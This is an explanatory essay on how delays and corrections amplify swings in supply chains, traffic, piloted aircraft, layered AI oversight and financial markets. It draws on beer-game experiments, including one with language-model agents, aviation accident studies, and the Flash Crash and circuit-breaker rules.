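This is a minimum, because buyers also hold safety stock and adjust it as their estimates change. With long lead times, safety stock may amount to several weeks of sales, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*.

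With a lead time of four weeks and a ten-week average, each stage multiplies the variance by at least 2.12, so three stages multiply it by at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. If all three follow the rule exactly, the factor is 13.5. It is higher than the minimum because an unusually high order tends to be followed ten weeks later by a low one, and the next stage's forecast responds to the difference between the two.

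Amplification depends only on the ratio L/p. The share 1/p acts like a gain because it sets how strongly one week's sales move the forecast. It multiplies the delay, much as the bather's gain does in the shower. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of ten therefore has the same effect as halving the lead time. Either change cuts the minimum amplification to 1.48 per stage and 3.2 over three stages.

A longer average makes the stage slower to detect a real change in demand. Ten weeks after a lasting rise in sales, a 20-week average reflects only half of the increase. Until the average catches up, the stage's stock target is too low, so it must either risk running out or pay for more safety stock.

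### One week of the beer game

In the *beer game*, which MIT developed to teach management, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. They may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week and each case owed to a customer costs $1, so players want small stocks without running out. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, give the order of events in a week:

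1. The beer that the supplier shipped two weeks ago arrives.
2. The order that the customer sent two weeks ago arrives. (The retailer sees this week's demand at once.)
3. The player ships what she can and owes the rest.
4. She decides how much to order from her supplier, which is her only decision.

In the beer distribution game, an order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive, so everyone except the factory waits at least four weeks for a delivery. The factory waits three weeks.

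The next table shows two retailers playing the classic version of the game, in which customers buy four cases a week until week 5 and eight from then on. Both retailers want to keep 12 cases in stock, expect demand to stay at its latest level, and have a supplier who always delivers. Negative stock means beer owed to customers.

| Week | Stock, ignoring beer on the way | Order | Stock, counting beer on the way | Order |
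|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 8 |
| 8 | −4 | 24 | −4 | 8 |
| 9 | 0 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 11 | 20 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 13 | 48 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 14 | 52 | 0 | 12 | 8 |

The retailer who ignores beer already on the way reorders every week to fill the same gap, because her earlier orders haven't arrived yet. By week 14 she has more than four times the stock she wanted. The other retailer works out in week 5 that she will need to keep 32 cases on the way, orders the missing amount once, and is back on target in week 9. Neither can avoid the shortage in week 8, because they did not order enough beer in time to prevent it.

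Even the careful retailer sends her wholesaler one order three times as large as the new demand. Counting the goods already on the way steadies her own stock but doesn't stop all of the amplification.

### How people play

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987; published as a journal article in 1989) analyzed 11 games played by students and executives. Customer demand rose once, from four to eight cases. Factory orders peaked at 32 on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of retailers' orders. Orders and stocks swung in cycles of about 21 weeks. Teams spent ten times what they would have spent by following a simple ordering rule with the same information.

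Sterman fitted a rule to each player's decisions and found that on average they accounted for only 34 percent of the beer on the way. One factory player ignored that beer and ordered 65 percent of the gap in stock every week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20, this player's rose to 50, and the factory ended up with 69 cases. At another factory, the player counted all the beer on the way and corrected 35 percent of the gap each week. That factory's orders swung less than its distributor's, so one careful player can damp a swing that others built up.

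Afterwards, Sterman asked the players to draw what they thought customer demand had been. Most drew a large wave and blamed their results on it, although demand had changed only once. People in such a chain can attribute swings they helped cause to the outside world, and then ask for better forecasts.

Lee and colleagues proposed that players in these games had good reason to treat higher orders as a sign of rising demand and to order more, because they didn't know the pattern of demand. Croson and Donohue tested this by telling 44 students that customers would buy between zero and eight cases a week, each number equally likely, and leaving this written on the board. The best policy for the team was then to pass on each order unchanged. The variance of orders still grew at 82 percent of the links between players, and average variance increased 5.4-fold from retailer to factory, almost the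 same as in Sterman's games. On average, players ordered 0.24 cases less for each extra case in stock, but only 0.03 less for each extra case on the way. Twenty people from a logistics managers' association, some of whom already knew the game, did slightly better, with variance growing at 75 percent of the links.

These results show that the effect persists without rational forecasting, though forecasting may still be a cause in real markets, where demand does change. A player might also reasonably doubt that her teammates will pass orders on unchanged, and order extra to protect herself.

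### Language models in the same game

AI agents make some of the same mistakes. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language models and compared them with teams drawn from more than 100 students. The table shows the total cost of a 25-week game over 30 identical runs.

| Model | Average cost | Most expensive run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
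|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Without special training or help, GPT-5 mini incurred costs 33 percent lower than the student teams did, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 percent lower. With spending limits and shared information, the best setup's costs were 80 percent lower. None of these models is among the strongest of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems could achieve.

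The variation between runs is harder to dismiss. Customer demand and the instructions were the same every time, yet the agents' orders differed between runs, and these differences grew from retailer to factory and from week to week. Long and colleagues call this the *agent bullwhip*. It appeared even when customers bought exactly four cases every week, so the agents created the fluctuations themselves.

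Sampling 10 or even 100 answers per decision and taking the most common one did not remove the differences, which suggests they were not only random noise in the models' answers. Long and colleagues attribute the failure to systematic errors that a majority vote repeats, such as overreacting to a backlog or neglecting beer already on its way. Another simulation, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), distinguishes agents that react to their own position from agents that reason about the whole chain, and attributes the bullwhip effect to friction between the two.

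Training worked better when it covered the whole chain. The researchers trained the model in the table on experience from all four positions, although each copy had only local information when it played. When they instead trained a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone, variation fell only mildly and extreme orders remained.

### Waves in traffic

Cars on a crowded road form a chain too. Each driver reacts a little late to the car ahead and brakes harder than that car did. If every driver enlarges the disturbance by 10 percent, it is nearly seven times as large after 20 cars.

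Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic Jams without Bottlenecks*, asked 22 people to drive around a 230-meter circular track at a steady speed of about 30 kilometers an hour. The cars moved freely at first, but small differences in speed grew until some cars had to stop, even though the track had no narrowing, junction or accident. The jam traveled backwards around the circle.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the experiment with more than 20 cars, one of them under automatic control. The automated car drove close to the average speed and let the gap ahead open and close instead of matching every change in the speed of the car in front. The wave died down, and the cars used up to about 40 percent less fuel. This method works better on a circular track because every disturbance has to pass the automated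 car on each lap. On an open road, human drivers behind it could build up a new wave.

### Chains of overseers

Oversight of AI often runs through layers. Users report problems to a developer, the developer reports to a regulator, and the regulator advises a legislature. Comparing this to a supply chain is an analogy, and no study seems to have measured whether responses grow from one layer to the next.

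The forecasting mechanism carries over most exactly to oversight. Suppose harmful incidents vary randomly from month to month around a steady average. A developer sets its safeguards for the level it expects four months ahead, which it predicts by extending the trend of the past ten months. That level is the present one plus 4/10 of the change over those ten months, the same formula as for the retailer's order. If the regulator then extends the trend in the developer's response in the same way, and the legislature extends the trend in the regulator's, the variance of the legislature's response is 13.5 times that of the incidents. Bodies that have to plan further ahead amplify the variation more. A legislature whose laws take effect after three years, and which extends a trend from a single year, multiplies the variance by 25 on its own.

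Overseers can also ignore corrections already under way, and layered oversight is in one respect more exposed to this mistake than a supply chain. Each player in the beer game corrects her own stock, whereas several layers of overseers often correct the same AI system. Suppose a developer and a regulator each correct 3 percent of the remaining error a day, both with a delay of 30 days. Either loop would be stable alone. Together they correct 6 percent a day, which exceeds the stability limit of 5.2 percent for that delay, so their combined corrections produce growing swings.

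Batching only partly applies to oversight. A developer that has ten incidents a week but reports quarterly sends nothing for 12 weeks and then 130 incidents at once. A regulator who reads the incident dates will see that the rate is constant, but legislators who hear only of 130 new incidents may not. Shortage gaming has a plausible counterpart when reviewers are overloaded, because people who want a reviewer's attention can exaggerate how urgent their reports are. Price changes have no obvious counterpart.

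Two differences weaken the analogy. A legislature doesn't rely only on what the regulator passes on, since its members also read the news and hear from users directly. Reports can also shrink or vanish on the way up, whereas a supplier always learns of an order. Early warnings faded this way between layers inside OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company later shut down the main model altogether, which is more like a switch with a high threshold than a bullwhip.

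Australia's response to the Medicare breach looks more like amplification, since the incident led to plans for national legislation even though the agency concerned rated it as low in impact. But ministers may have been reacting to a wider risk that the breach revealed, which would justify a larger response. This case alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Damping the chain

Giving every stage the original data removes part of the amplification. If all three stages in the earlier calculation forecast from retail sales instead of incoming orders, the amplification factor drops from 13.5 to 6.3. It stays above 1 because each stage still adjusts its stock to cover its own lead time. Lee and colleagues therefore also suggest letting one company forecast and order for the whole chain, as Procter & Gamble did for diapers sold at Walmart. For AI incidents, the more modest step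 of sharing data would mean a shared database of original, dated reports that regulators and legislators can read without relying on a developer's summary.

Experiments give mixed support for sharing information. When Croson and Donohue showed players everyone's stock, orders varied less, but variance still grew at 69 percent of the links, and 42 of 44 players still gave too little weight to beer on the way. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"*, organized larger repetitions at two universities. Sharing reduced order variation at both, but the reduction was statistically significant at only one. Long and colleagues found that telling agents the current customer demand cut costs by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility greatly helped a weaker model, but more advanced models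 did worse than with current demand alone.

Smoothing responses also helps. Lee and colleagues describe contracts under which a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery and may change it by at most 30 percent four weeks later and 15 percent four weeks after that. In the experiments with AI agents, a fixed budget for orders cut costs by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. A regulator could similarly limit how far a single revision changes its rules. Such a limit suits harms that fluctuate or accumulate slowly, but it would be dangerous for a harm that grows by itself, because a capped response may never catch up.

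To count corrections under way, a regulator needs a list of the measures already decided, with the expected date and size of each one's effect. Suppose a system causes 100 incidents a month, the regulator's target is 20, and a fix that is still reaching customers should prevent 50. A new measure should then aim to prevent 30 incidents rather than 80. The behavior of the players who could see everyone's stock suggests that displaying such a list isn't enough, so the procedure should require the regulator to subtract the expected effects. The weak point of this method is the estimate of 50, because the developer usually supplies it and may overstate it to avoid new rules. The regulator should therefore count only as much of the effect as early results support.

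## Human operators in fast machines

Engineers have measured gain and delay in pilots for decades, but nobody has measured either precisely in a regulator. A *pilot-induced oscillation* is an unwanted swinging of an aircraft sustained by the pilot's own corrections. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a study NASA requested, instead uses the term "pilot-involved" because most severe cases come from design flaws that mislead the pilot.

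### The crossover model

A pilot holds an aircraft's nose level by watching how far it has strayed and moving the stick to bring it back. If the nose turns at a steady rate while the pilot holds the stick off center, moving the stick in proportion to the error is enough. In a more sluggish aircraft, the pilot has to anticipate where the nose is going. Pilots adapt so well that pilot and aircraft together behave much the same in either case.

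McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, describe this combined behavior with the *crossover model*. Near the crossover frequency ω_c, one trip round the loop of pilot and aircraft is approximately

L(iω) = ω_c·e^(−iωτ)/(iω)

This is the same loop as in the shower, with ω_c as the correction rate k, so it is stable only if ω_c·τ is below π/2. The delay τ includes the pilot's reaction time, muscle delay, and the aircraft's small lags.

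For an aircraft that handles very well, the National Research Council puts τ at about 0.3 seconds, including about 0.1 from the aircraft. The correction rate then has to stay below 5.2 per second. Elsewhere the study gets almost the same limit from the pilot's lags alone, so the split between person and machine is rough. A pilot doing precise work, such as refueling in flight, has a phase margin of about 25 degrees. In the model, the pilot then corrects at a rate of 3.8 per second, with room for another 0.11 seconds of delay. A flight computer that adds 0.1 seconds reduces the margin to 3 degrees, which leaves room for only about 0.01 seconds more.

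The US military standard MIL-F-8785C limits the delay between a movement of the stick and the aircraft's response. It allows 0.10 seconds for Level 1, where the aircraft is clearly adequate for its mission, 0.20 for Level 2, where the pilot has to work harder, and 0.25 for Level 3, where the pilot can still control the aircraft safely but the workload is excessive. The next table, calculated from the crossover model, adds 0.2 seconds to each limit for the pilot's own delay. It compares a gentle pilot, who corrects at a rate of 2 per second, with a tight one, who corrects at 3.8. The swing columns give the size of each swing relative to the one before.

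| Delay of the aircraft | Gentle pilot: phase margin | Gentle pilot: swing | Tight pilot: phase margin | Tight pilot: swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s (Level 1) | 56° | 0.11 | 25° | 0.60 |
| 0.20 s (Level 2) | 44° | 0.29 | 3° | 0.95 |
| 0.25 s (Level 3) | 38° | 0.38 | none | 1.13 |

A pilot who flies gently could fly all three aircraft for years without an oscillation, which helps to explain why testing can miss such faults. The National Research Council describes a helicopter that many pilots flew without trouble until a test program required them to perform demanding maneuvers to a set precision.

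Flight tests support the model's emphasis on delay. The National Research Council compares two aircraft configurations that were almost identical except for their lag at high frequencies. One standard measure of that lag was 0.054 seconds in the first configuration and 0.19 seconds in the second. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, pilots rated the first configuration 2 and 3 and the second 8 and 10. The second also oscillated several times during the tests.

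### When the controls can't keep up

The model assumes that the control surfaces follow the stick, but the actuators that move them have a top speed. Suppose a pilot swings the stick so far and so fast that following it would take r times that speed. Once r exceeds 1.86, the surface travels at top speed all the time. It reverses only when it meets a command that has already turned back, so it lags behind the stick by

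φ = arccos(π/(2r))

The lag is 38 degrees when r is 2 and 58 degrees when r is 3. It grows with the size of the pilot's movements, so a pilot who makes larger movements to correct a growing error also lengthens the delay.

In an example from the National Research Council, a pilot with a phase margin of 25 degrees loses all of it by moving the stick 10 to 20 percent further, which has the same effect as adding 0.12 seconds of delay. The example counts only the lag, but a control surface that can't keep up also moves less far than the pilot commands, which acts like a lower gain and restores some stability. When the crossover model includes both effects, large swings keep growing only if the margin was already below about 19 degrees. The study's chapter on types of oscillation also gives a figure of less than 20 degrees. By this reckoning, the tight pilot in the table would avoid growing swings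 in the Level 1 aircraft but not in the Level 2 one.

Careful testing in small steps can miss this danger. The National Research Council quotes an account of an F-14 fighter test. The fighter's backup control system cut the top speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The test team approached a tanker aircraft in stages and found the handling excellent up to about five feet from the refueling basket. When the probe touched the basket, the fighter oscillated so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Instruments on a later flight with a similar result showed that the pilot's movements had tripled in the last seconds. The pilot had switched from keeping formation with the tanker, which takes precision to within feet, to aiming at the basket, which takes precision to within inches.

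The prototype YF-22 fighter crashed at Edwards Air Force Base on April 25, 1992, after its software sharply raised the gain, which is how strongly the aircraft responds to a given stick movement. The pilot had broken off a low approach and was climbing away. When he raised the landing gear at about 40 feet, the flight control system switched to higher-gain settings that engineers had designed for high altitude. The team had also left on thrust vectoring, which steers the engine exhaust, although test procedures required the crew to switch it off at low altitude. The nose swung up and down every 1.5 seconds, and after four or five swings the aircraft hit the runway, but the pilot survived.

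Flight data in the National Research Council's account show the YF-22's tail surfaces swinging about 20 degrees each way. The actuators could move them at no more than 60 degrees per second, so a full cycle needed at least 1.3 of the 1.5 seconds available. The pilot thought something had broken, but investigators found no malfunction.

The first prototype of Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed in February 1989 after it began to oscillate while approaching to land. (The National Research Council lists this accident under 1990.) Another Gripen crashed at a public display in Stockholm in 1993. The pilot rolled sharply to level the wings, and the actuators reached first the limit of their travel and then their top speed. The aircraft rolled further than he expected, so he reversed the stick, which demanded more from actuators already at their limits. The delay between stick and pitch response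 rose from under 0.1 seconds to about 0.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched up steeply, and he ejected after 5.9 seconds.

The pilot's delay of 0.2 seconds and the aircraft's delay of 0.8 seconds add up to one second, which lowers the limit on the correction rate to 1.6 per second, less than half the tight pilot's rate. Even so, the National Research Council treats the accident as ultimately non-oscillatory. The Gripen's airframe is unstable by design, and the computer that steadies it uses the same actuators as the pilot. Once they were saturated, the aircraft lost its automatic stabilization as well. The pilot could not feel the saturation because the Gripen's stick has no mechanical link to the control surfaces. In older designs, the stick became harder to move when the actuators reached their limit.

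### Letting go of the stick

In 1960, a T-38 trainer began shaking because of an instability in its automatic stabilizer, while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. He switched the stabilizer off and tried to steady the aircraft by hand. The National Research Council reports that within about a cycle the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g, and that the swings then grew to 8 g, close to its design limit. The swings stopped when he stopped making control inputs.

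Releasing the stick reduces the pilot's gain to zero. Most aircraft have enough natural damping that the swing dies out once the late corrections stop. A smaller reduction can also work. If the tight pilot in the Level 3 aircraft halves the correction rate, each swing is about a third the size of the one before.

A pilot can let go of the controls only if the aircraft is stable without help and has room to settle. At 40 feet, the YF-22 had little room. The stress of an emergency also tends to raise the pilot's gain just when it should fall. Knowing about the problem in advance helps, as the National Research Council saw in a demonstration at Niagara Falls. Engineers slowed the simulated actuators of a Learjet, and an instructor told the pilot to switch to a different touchdown point late in the approach. On the first attempt the aircraft oscillated, and the instructor had to abandon the landing.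 On a later approach with the same settings, the pilot knew what to expect and avoided the oscillation by handling the controls differently.

### Move and wait

When feedback is delayed by seconds instead of tenths of a second, people often stop correcting continuously. In William Ferrell's *Remote Manipulation with Transmission Delay* (1965), people operated a simple remote-controlled arm with delays of roughly one to three seconds. They made a move, waited to see its result, and then made the next one.

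This *move-and-wait strategy* costs time. A task that takes T₀ seconds without delay and needs n pauses takes about

T₀ + n·(τ + r)

where τ is the delay and r the time needed to react to each new view. With a delay of 3 seconds, a reaction time of 0.3 and five pauses, a 10-second task takes 26.5 seconds. More accurate work usually needs more moves and so more pauses. Ferrell found that he could predict completion times fairly well from measurements made without delay.

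The strategy is stable because the operator makes each move after seeing the effects of all earlier ones. The limit on the gain is therefore 2, as in the shower without delay, however long the wait. The bather with a gain of 0.5 and a delay of four steps produced growing swings when she corrected at every step. If she makes the same half-correction only every fifth step, the error falls to 0.5 after five steps, 0.25 after ten and 0.06 after twenty.

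Waiting is safe in Ferrell's task because an object on a table stays where it is. It also suits a regulator who adjusts a rule for a slowly changing market, but not a security team facing a program that doubles every 12 hours. A driver can't keep a car in its lane this way, because every disturbance during the wait goes uncorrected.

### Taking over from automation

Pilots of modern aircraft spend most of their time supervising automatic systems and have to take control immediately if something fails. Drivers of partly automated cars are in a similar position. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies, most of them done in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds to respond on average, but averages ranged from less than one second to nearly twenty across different conditions. A car at 120 kilometers an hour covers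 90 meters in 2.7 seconds.

Drivers responded later when they held a phone or looked away from the road, and sooner when the situation was urgent or they had already practiced a takeover. Response times also varied more when the average was longer, so conditions that slow the typical driver slow some drivers much more. A safe system therefore has to allow far more time than the average driver needs. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop itself.

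Drivers need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after resuming control. The takeover time is a single gap during which nobody corrects anything, so by itself it can make a response too late but can't cause an oscillation. Overcorrection becomes a danger afterwards, when someone who doesn't yet have a feel for the machine has to correct a large error quickly.

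Automation can also hide a problem until it hands over control. The National Research Council describes the crash of an ATR 72 airliner at Roselawn, Indiana (its study says Illinois), in October 1994. Severe icing is thought to have weakened the pilots' control over the aircraft's roll while the autopilot compensated. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft handled differently from what the pilots were used to, and they never regained stable flight.

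### From the cockpit to the committee

The stability limit depends only on the correction rate multiplied by the delay. The tight pilot, who corrects at 3.8 per second with a delay of 0.3 seconds, is therefore as close to that limit as an oversight body that corrects 3.8 percent of an error per day with a delay of 30 days.

The rest of the comparison between pilots and committees is less exact. According to the National Research Council, models of pilots work for well-defined tasks that leave a trained person little choice about how to act. Even in flying, few tasks are like this, and pilots perform most maneuvers as practiced movements without continuous correction. A committee has far more freedom, since it can change its target, argue about what the error is, or do nothing for a year. It also makes decisions in separate steps, so it could adopt the move-and-wait strategy more easily than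 a pilot close to the ground. But after a public failure, a committee may face pressure to act again before its last measure has had time to work.

The actuator limit probably applies to oversight committees better than the pilot model does. Suppose a committee orders twenty new requirements a month, but the agency can put only ten into effect. The unfinished orders pile up, so each takes longer than the last. If the committee sees only that harm is still rising and orders more, it lengthens the delay in its own feedback loop, as the Gripen pilot did. A regular report on unfinished orders would warn the committee, as a stiff control stick once warned pilots.

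Committees also get much less practice than pilots. During tests of Sweden's J-35 fighter in 1960, pilots had 15 oscillations, seven of them on a pilot's first flight in the aircraft, and the National Research Council treats such cases as a normal part of learning. A thousand cycles take 25 minutes at the pace of the YF-22's swings, but would take more than three centuries for a committee with a 30-day delay, whose swings at the stability limit last 120 days. The committee could rehearse on a simulated system, but simulators have limits. After the YF-22 crash, many pilots flew the same sequence in a simulator under the known conditions, and none could reproduce the oscillation.

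## Trading systems and automatic halts

Financial markets have the longest record of people supervising machines that act within milliseconds. A trading error can begin and end before anyone reads the first alarm, so exchanges and regulators came to rely on *circuit breakers*, preset rules that automatically halt trading when a measured value passes a limit.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was 9 percent below the previous day's close. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index.

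Worries about Greek debt had already depressed prices, and buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk by more than half since the morning. A mutual fund company then set out to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. The company set its selling program to target 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
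| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start to sell as well; the E-mini falls 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon begins to recover |
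| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell rapidly and hold very little for long. They first bought contracts from the fund, then tried to get rid of them, largely by selling to one another. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program sold faster because its target was 9 percent of volume. This feedback loop would have kept increasing the program's sales if each contract it sold had led to more than 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, because 9 percent of that volume would have been more than one contract.

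The CME, which runs the E-mini market, disputed the emphasis on one seller. In a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the fund was selling. But these percentages understate the fund's influence, because much of the volume was traders passing the same contracts around, whereas the fund needed buyers who would keep what they bought.

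The pause came after the price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2 percent, in half a second. CME Group testified that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell had widened to 26 times its usual size. After the pause, the price rose by more than 40 points. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. However, the fund kept selling for more than five minutes after trading resumed, so the recovery did not depend on the selling program ending.

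The pause covered only the futures market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had internal limits that stopped their trading systems when prices moved too far. Each firm had good reason to stop and check its data, but when many stopped at once, some shares had almost no buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, some as low as a cent. The exchanges later canceled these trades.

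### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in its own software. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how a technician had installed a new program on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market. The eighth still held an old function, unused since 2003, and the new program reused the signal that activated it. An earlier change had also disconnected the counter that stopped the old function once an order was complete, so it kept sending orders.

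Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails about the error between 8:01 and the market's opening 89 minutes later. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. In the 45 minutes after the opening, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight unintentionally ended up owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and having sold $3.15 billion of others.

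Senior staff saw large positions building up right at the opening but did not know where they came from. Their monitoring tool lagged under heavy load, did not display limits, and mixed positions from several sources in one account. The system stayed connected to the market while they searched for the cause.

In one attempted repair, engineers then removed the new program from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse because those servers began to run the old function too.

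That repair was based on a misdiagnosis, which is a different failure from delay. In the basic loop, a misdiagnosis can make the gain negative, so each correction adds to the error. The error then grows at any delay, and grows fastest with no delay. If Knight's engineers had reached the same wrong conclusion five minutes earlier, all eight servers would have been faulty for five minutes longer.

Staff could have stopped the orders by disconnecting the system, without diagnosing the fault, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for when to do this. Knight also had no automatic stop for the system, although one of its trading groups used automatic stops for certain strategies. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any control that could stop orders. Knight accumulated positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second that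 morning, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets.

### The US rules

A circuit breaker reduces the decision lag to almost zero because people have agreed beforehand what will trigger it and what will happen then. It also works without a diagnosis of the cause, so it avoids Knight's second mistake. It detects a problem by measuring a number, so its usefulness depends on how well that number indicates a problem.

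US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. On the day of the Flash Crash, the first level was a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which the index narrowly missed. Today's rules use the S&P 500, compared with the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 7% | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
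| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

A second set of rules covers individual shares. In June 2010, regulators approved a five-minute halt for any covered share whose price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. But the halt came only after the bad trade had happened. From 2013, exchanges replaced that rule with *limit up–limit down*, which forbids trades outside a band around the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 percent either way, and it doubles near the close. If the best offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, or the best bid rises to the top, and stays there for 15 seconds, trading pauses for at least five minutes.

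The band filters out an isolated absurd price without stopping the market, while the pause allows time for a real change in value. However, a five-minute average lags the market, so it still reflects the earlier, higher prices after a sudden fall and the low prices after a sudden recovery.

### August 24, 2015

On August 24, 2015, fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening, severely testing the new rules. E-mini futures had already fallen by their 5 percent limit before 9:30, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip, because the index it used was partly out of date.

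The New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late that morning, and the official S&P 500 counted each one at Friday's closing price until it opened there. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the regulator's summary, reports that the official index therefore fell by at most 5.2 percent, while the same 500 shares were down 8 percent at current trading prices. A circuit breaker using those prices would have halted the whole market. It is less clear that a halt would have helped, because the largest fund tracking the index reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, before a 15-minute halt would have ended.

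Limit up–limit down, by contrast, triggered 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that about 85 percent of them affected exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of assets that trade like a single share. Professional traders normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. On August 24, much of the basket was not yet trading, so they couldn't be sure what it was worth or hedge their risk, and many cut back their trading.

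The halts were concentrated in relatively few funds. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 ETFs, of which 90 paused at least once, 50 more than four times and one 11 times. (Its covering memo states that 90 had no pauses, which contradicts the attached figures.) Three of the funds tracked the S&P 500. Two stayed close to the futures price, with bid-ask spreads (the gap between buying and selling prices) about six times the normal size. The third paused twice, and between the pauses its spread exceeded 250 times the average.

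Traders' withdrawal also caused pauses, so this pattern doesn't show that pauses drove traders away. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the pauses to a surge in trading combined with a shortage of standing offers. The ICI, which represents the fund industry, argued that limit up–limit down had worked and that flaws in other trading rules caused the trouble.

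But many of the pauses delayed the recovery. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, reports that 60 percent came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund worth $95 reopens at $70 with a band of 10 percent. As it rises, it pauses at $77, $84.70 and about $93. If trading resumes each time at the price where it paused, these three five-minute pauses delay the fund's return to $95 by 15 minutes. The rule was meant to stop prices from falling away from a fund's value, but it also paused trading as they returned to it. Exchanges have since changed their reopening rules so that trading elsewhere waits for an auction on the share's home exchange.

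### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended it for the day. The market hit both limits on January 4, the first trading day of the year, reaching the second about seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On January 7 the whole session lasted under half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

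Many observers blamed the *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and so help trigger it. If trading may stop when prices have fallen 5 percent, someone who needs cash today or fears worse news tomorrow has a reason to sell when they have fallen 4 percent.

The magnet effect is hard to measure because a price near a limit is likely to hit it anyway. Suppose a price moves at random with no trend, typically by 2 percent an hour. If the next limit is two percentage points away, as in China after the first halt, the chance of reaching it within an hour is 32 percent. If the limit is six points away, as in the United States, the chance is 0.3 percent. If nervous trading increases the typical move to 3 percent, the chances rise to 50 and 5 percent. China's narrower gap therefore made a second halt much more likely even without a magnet effect, and it meant that a magnet effect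 could raise the chance by more percentage points.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) derives the effect from rational behavior. Its model has two groups of investors who disagree about a share's prospects. The optimists normally borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it, and adjust their holdings as the price moves. During a halt they can't adjust, and a large enough loss could wipe out anyone who has borrowed. So they sell shares to reduce their debt before the halt, at a price the pessimists are willing to pay. The price when the halt begins is therefore the pessimists' valuation, even if they own little of the market.

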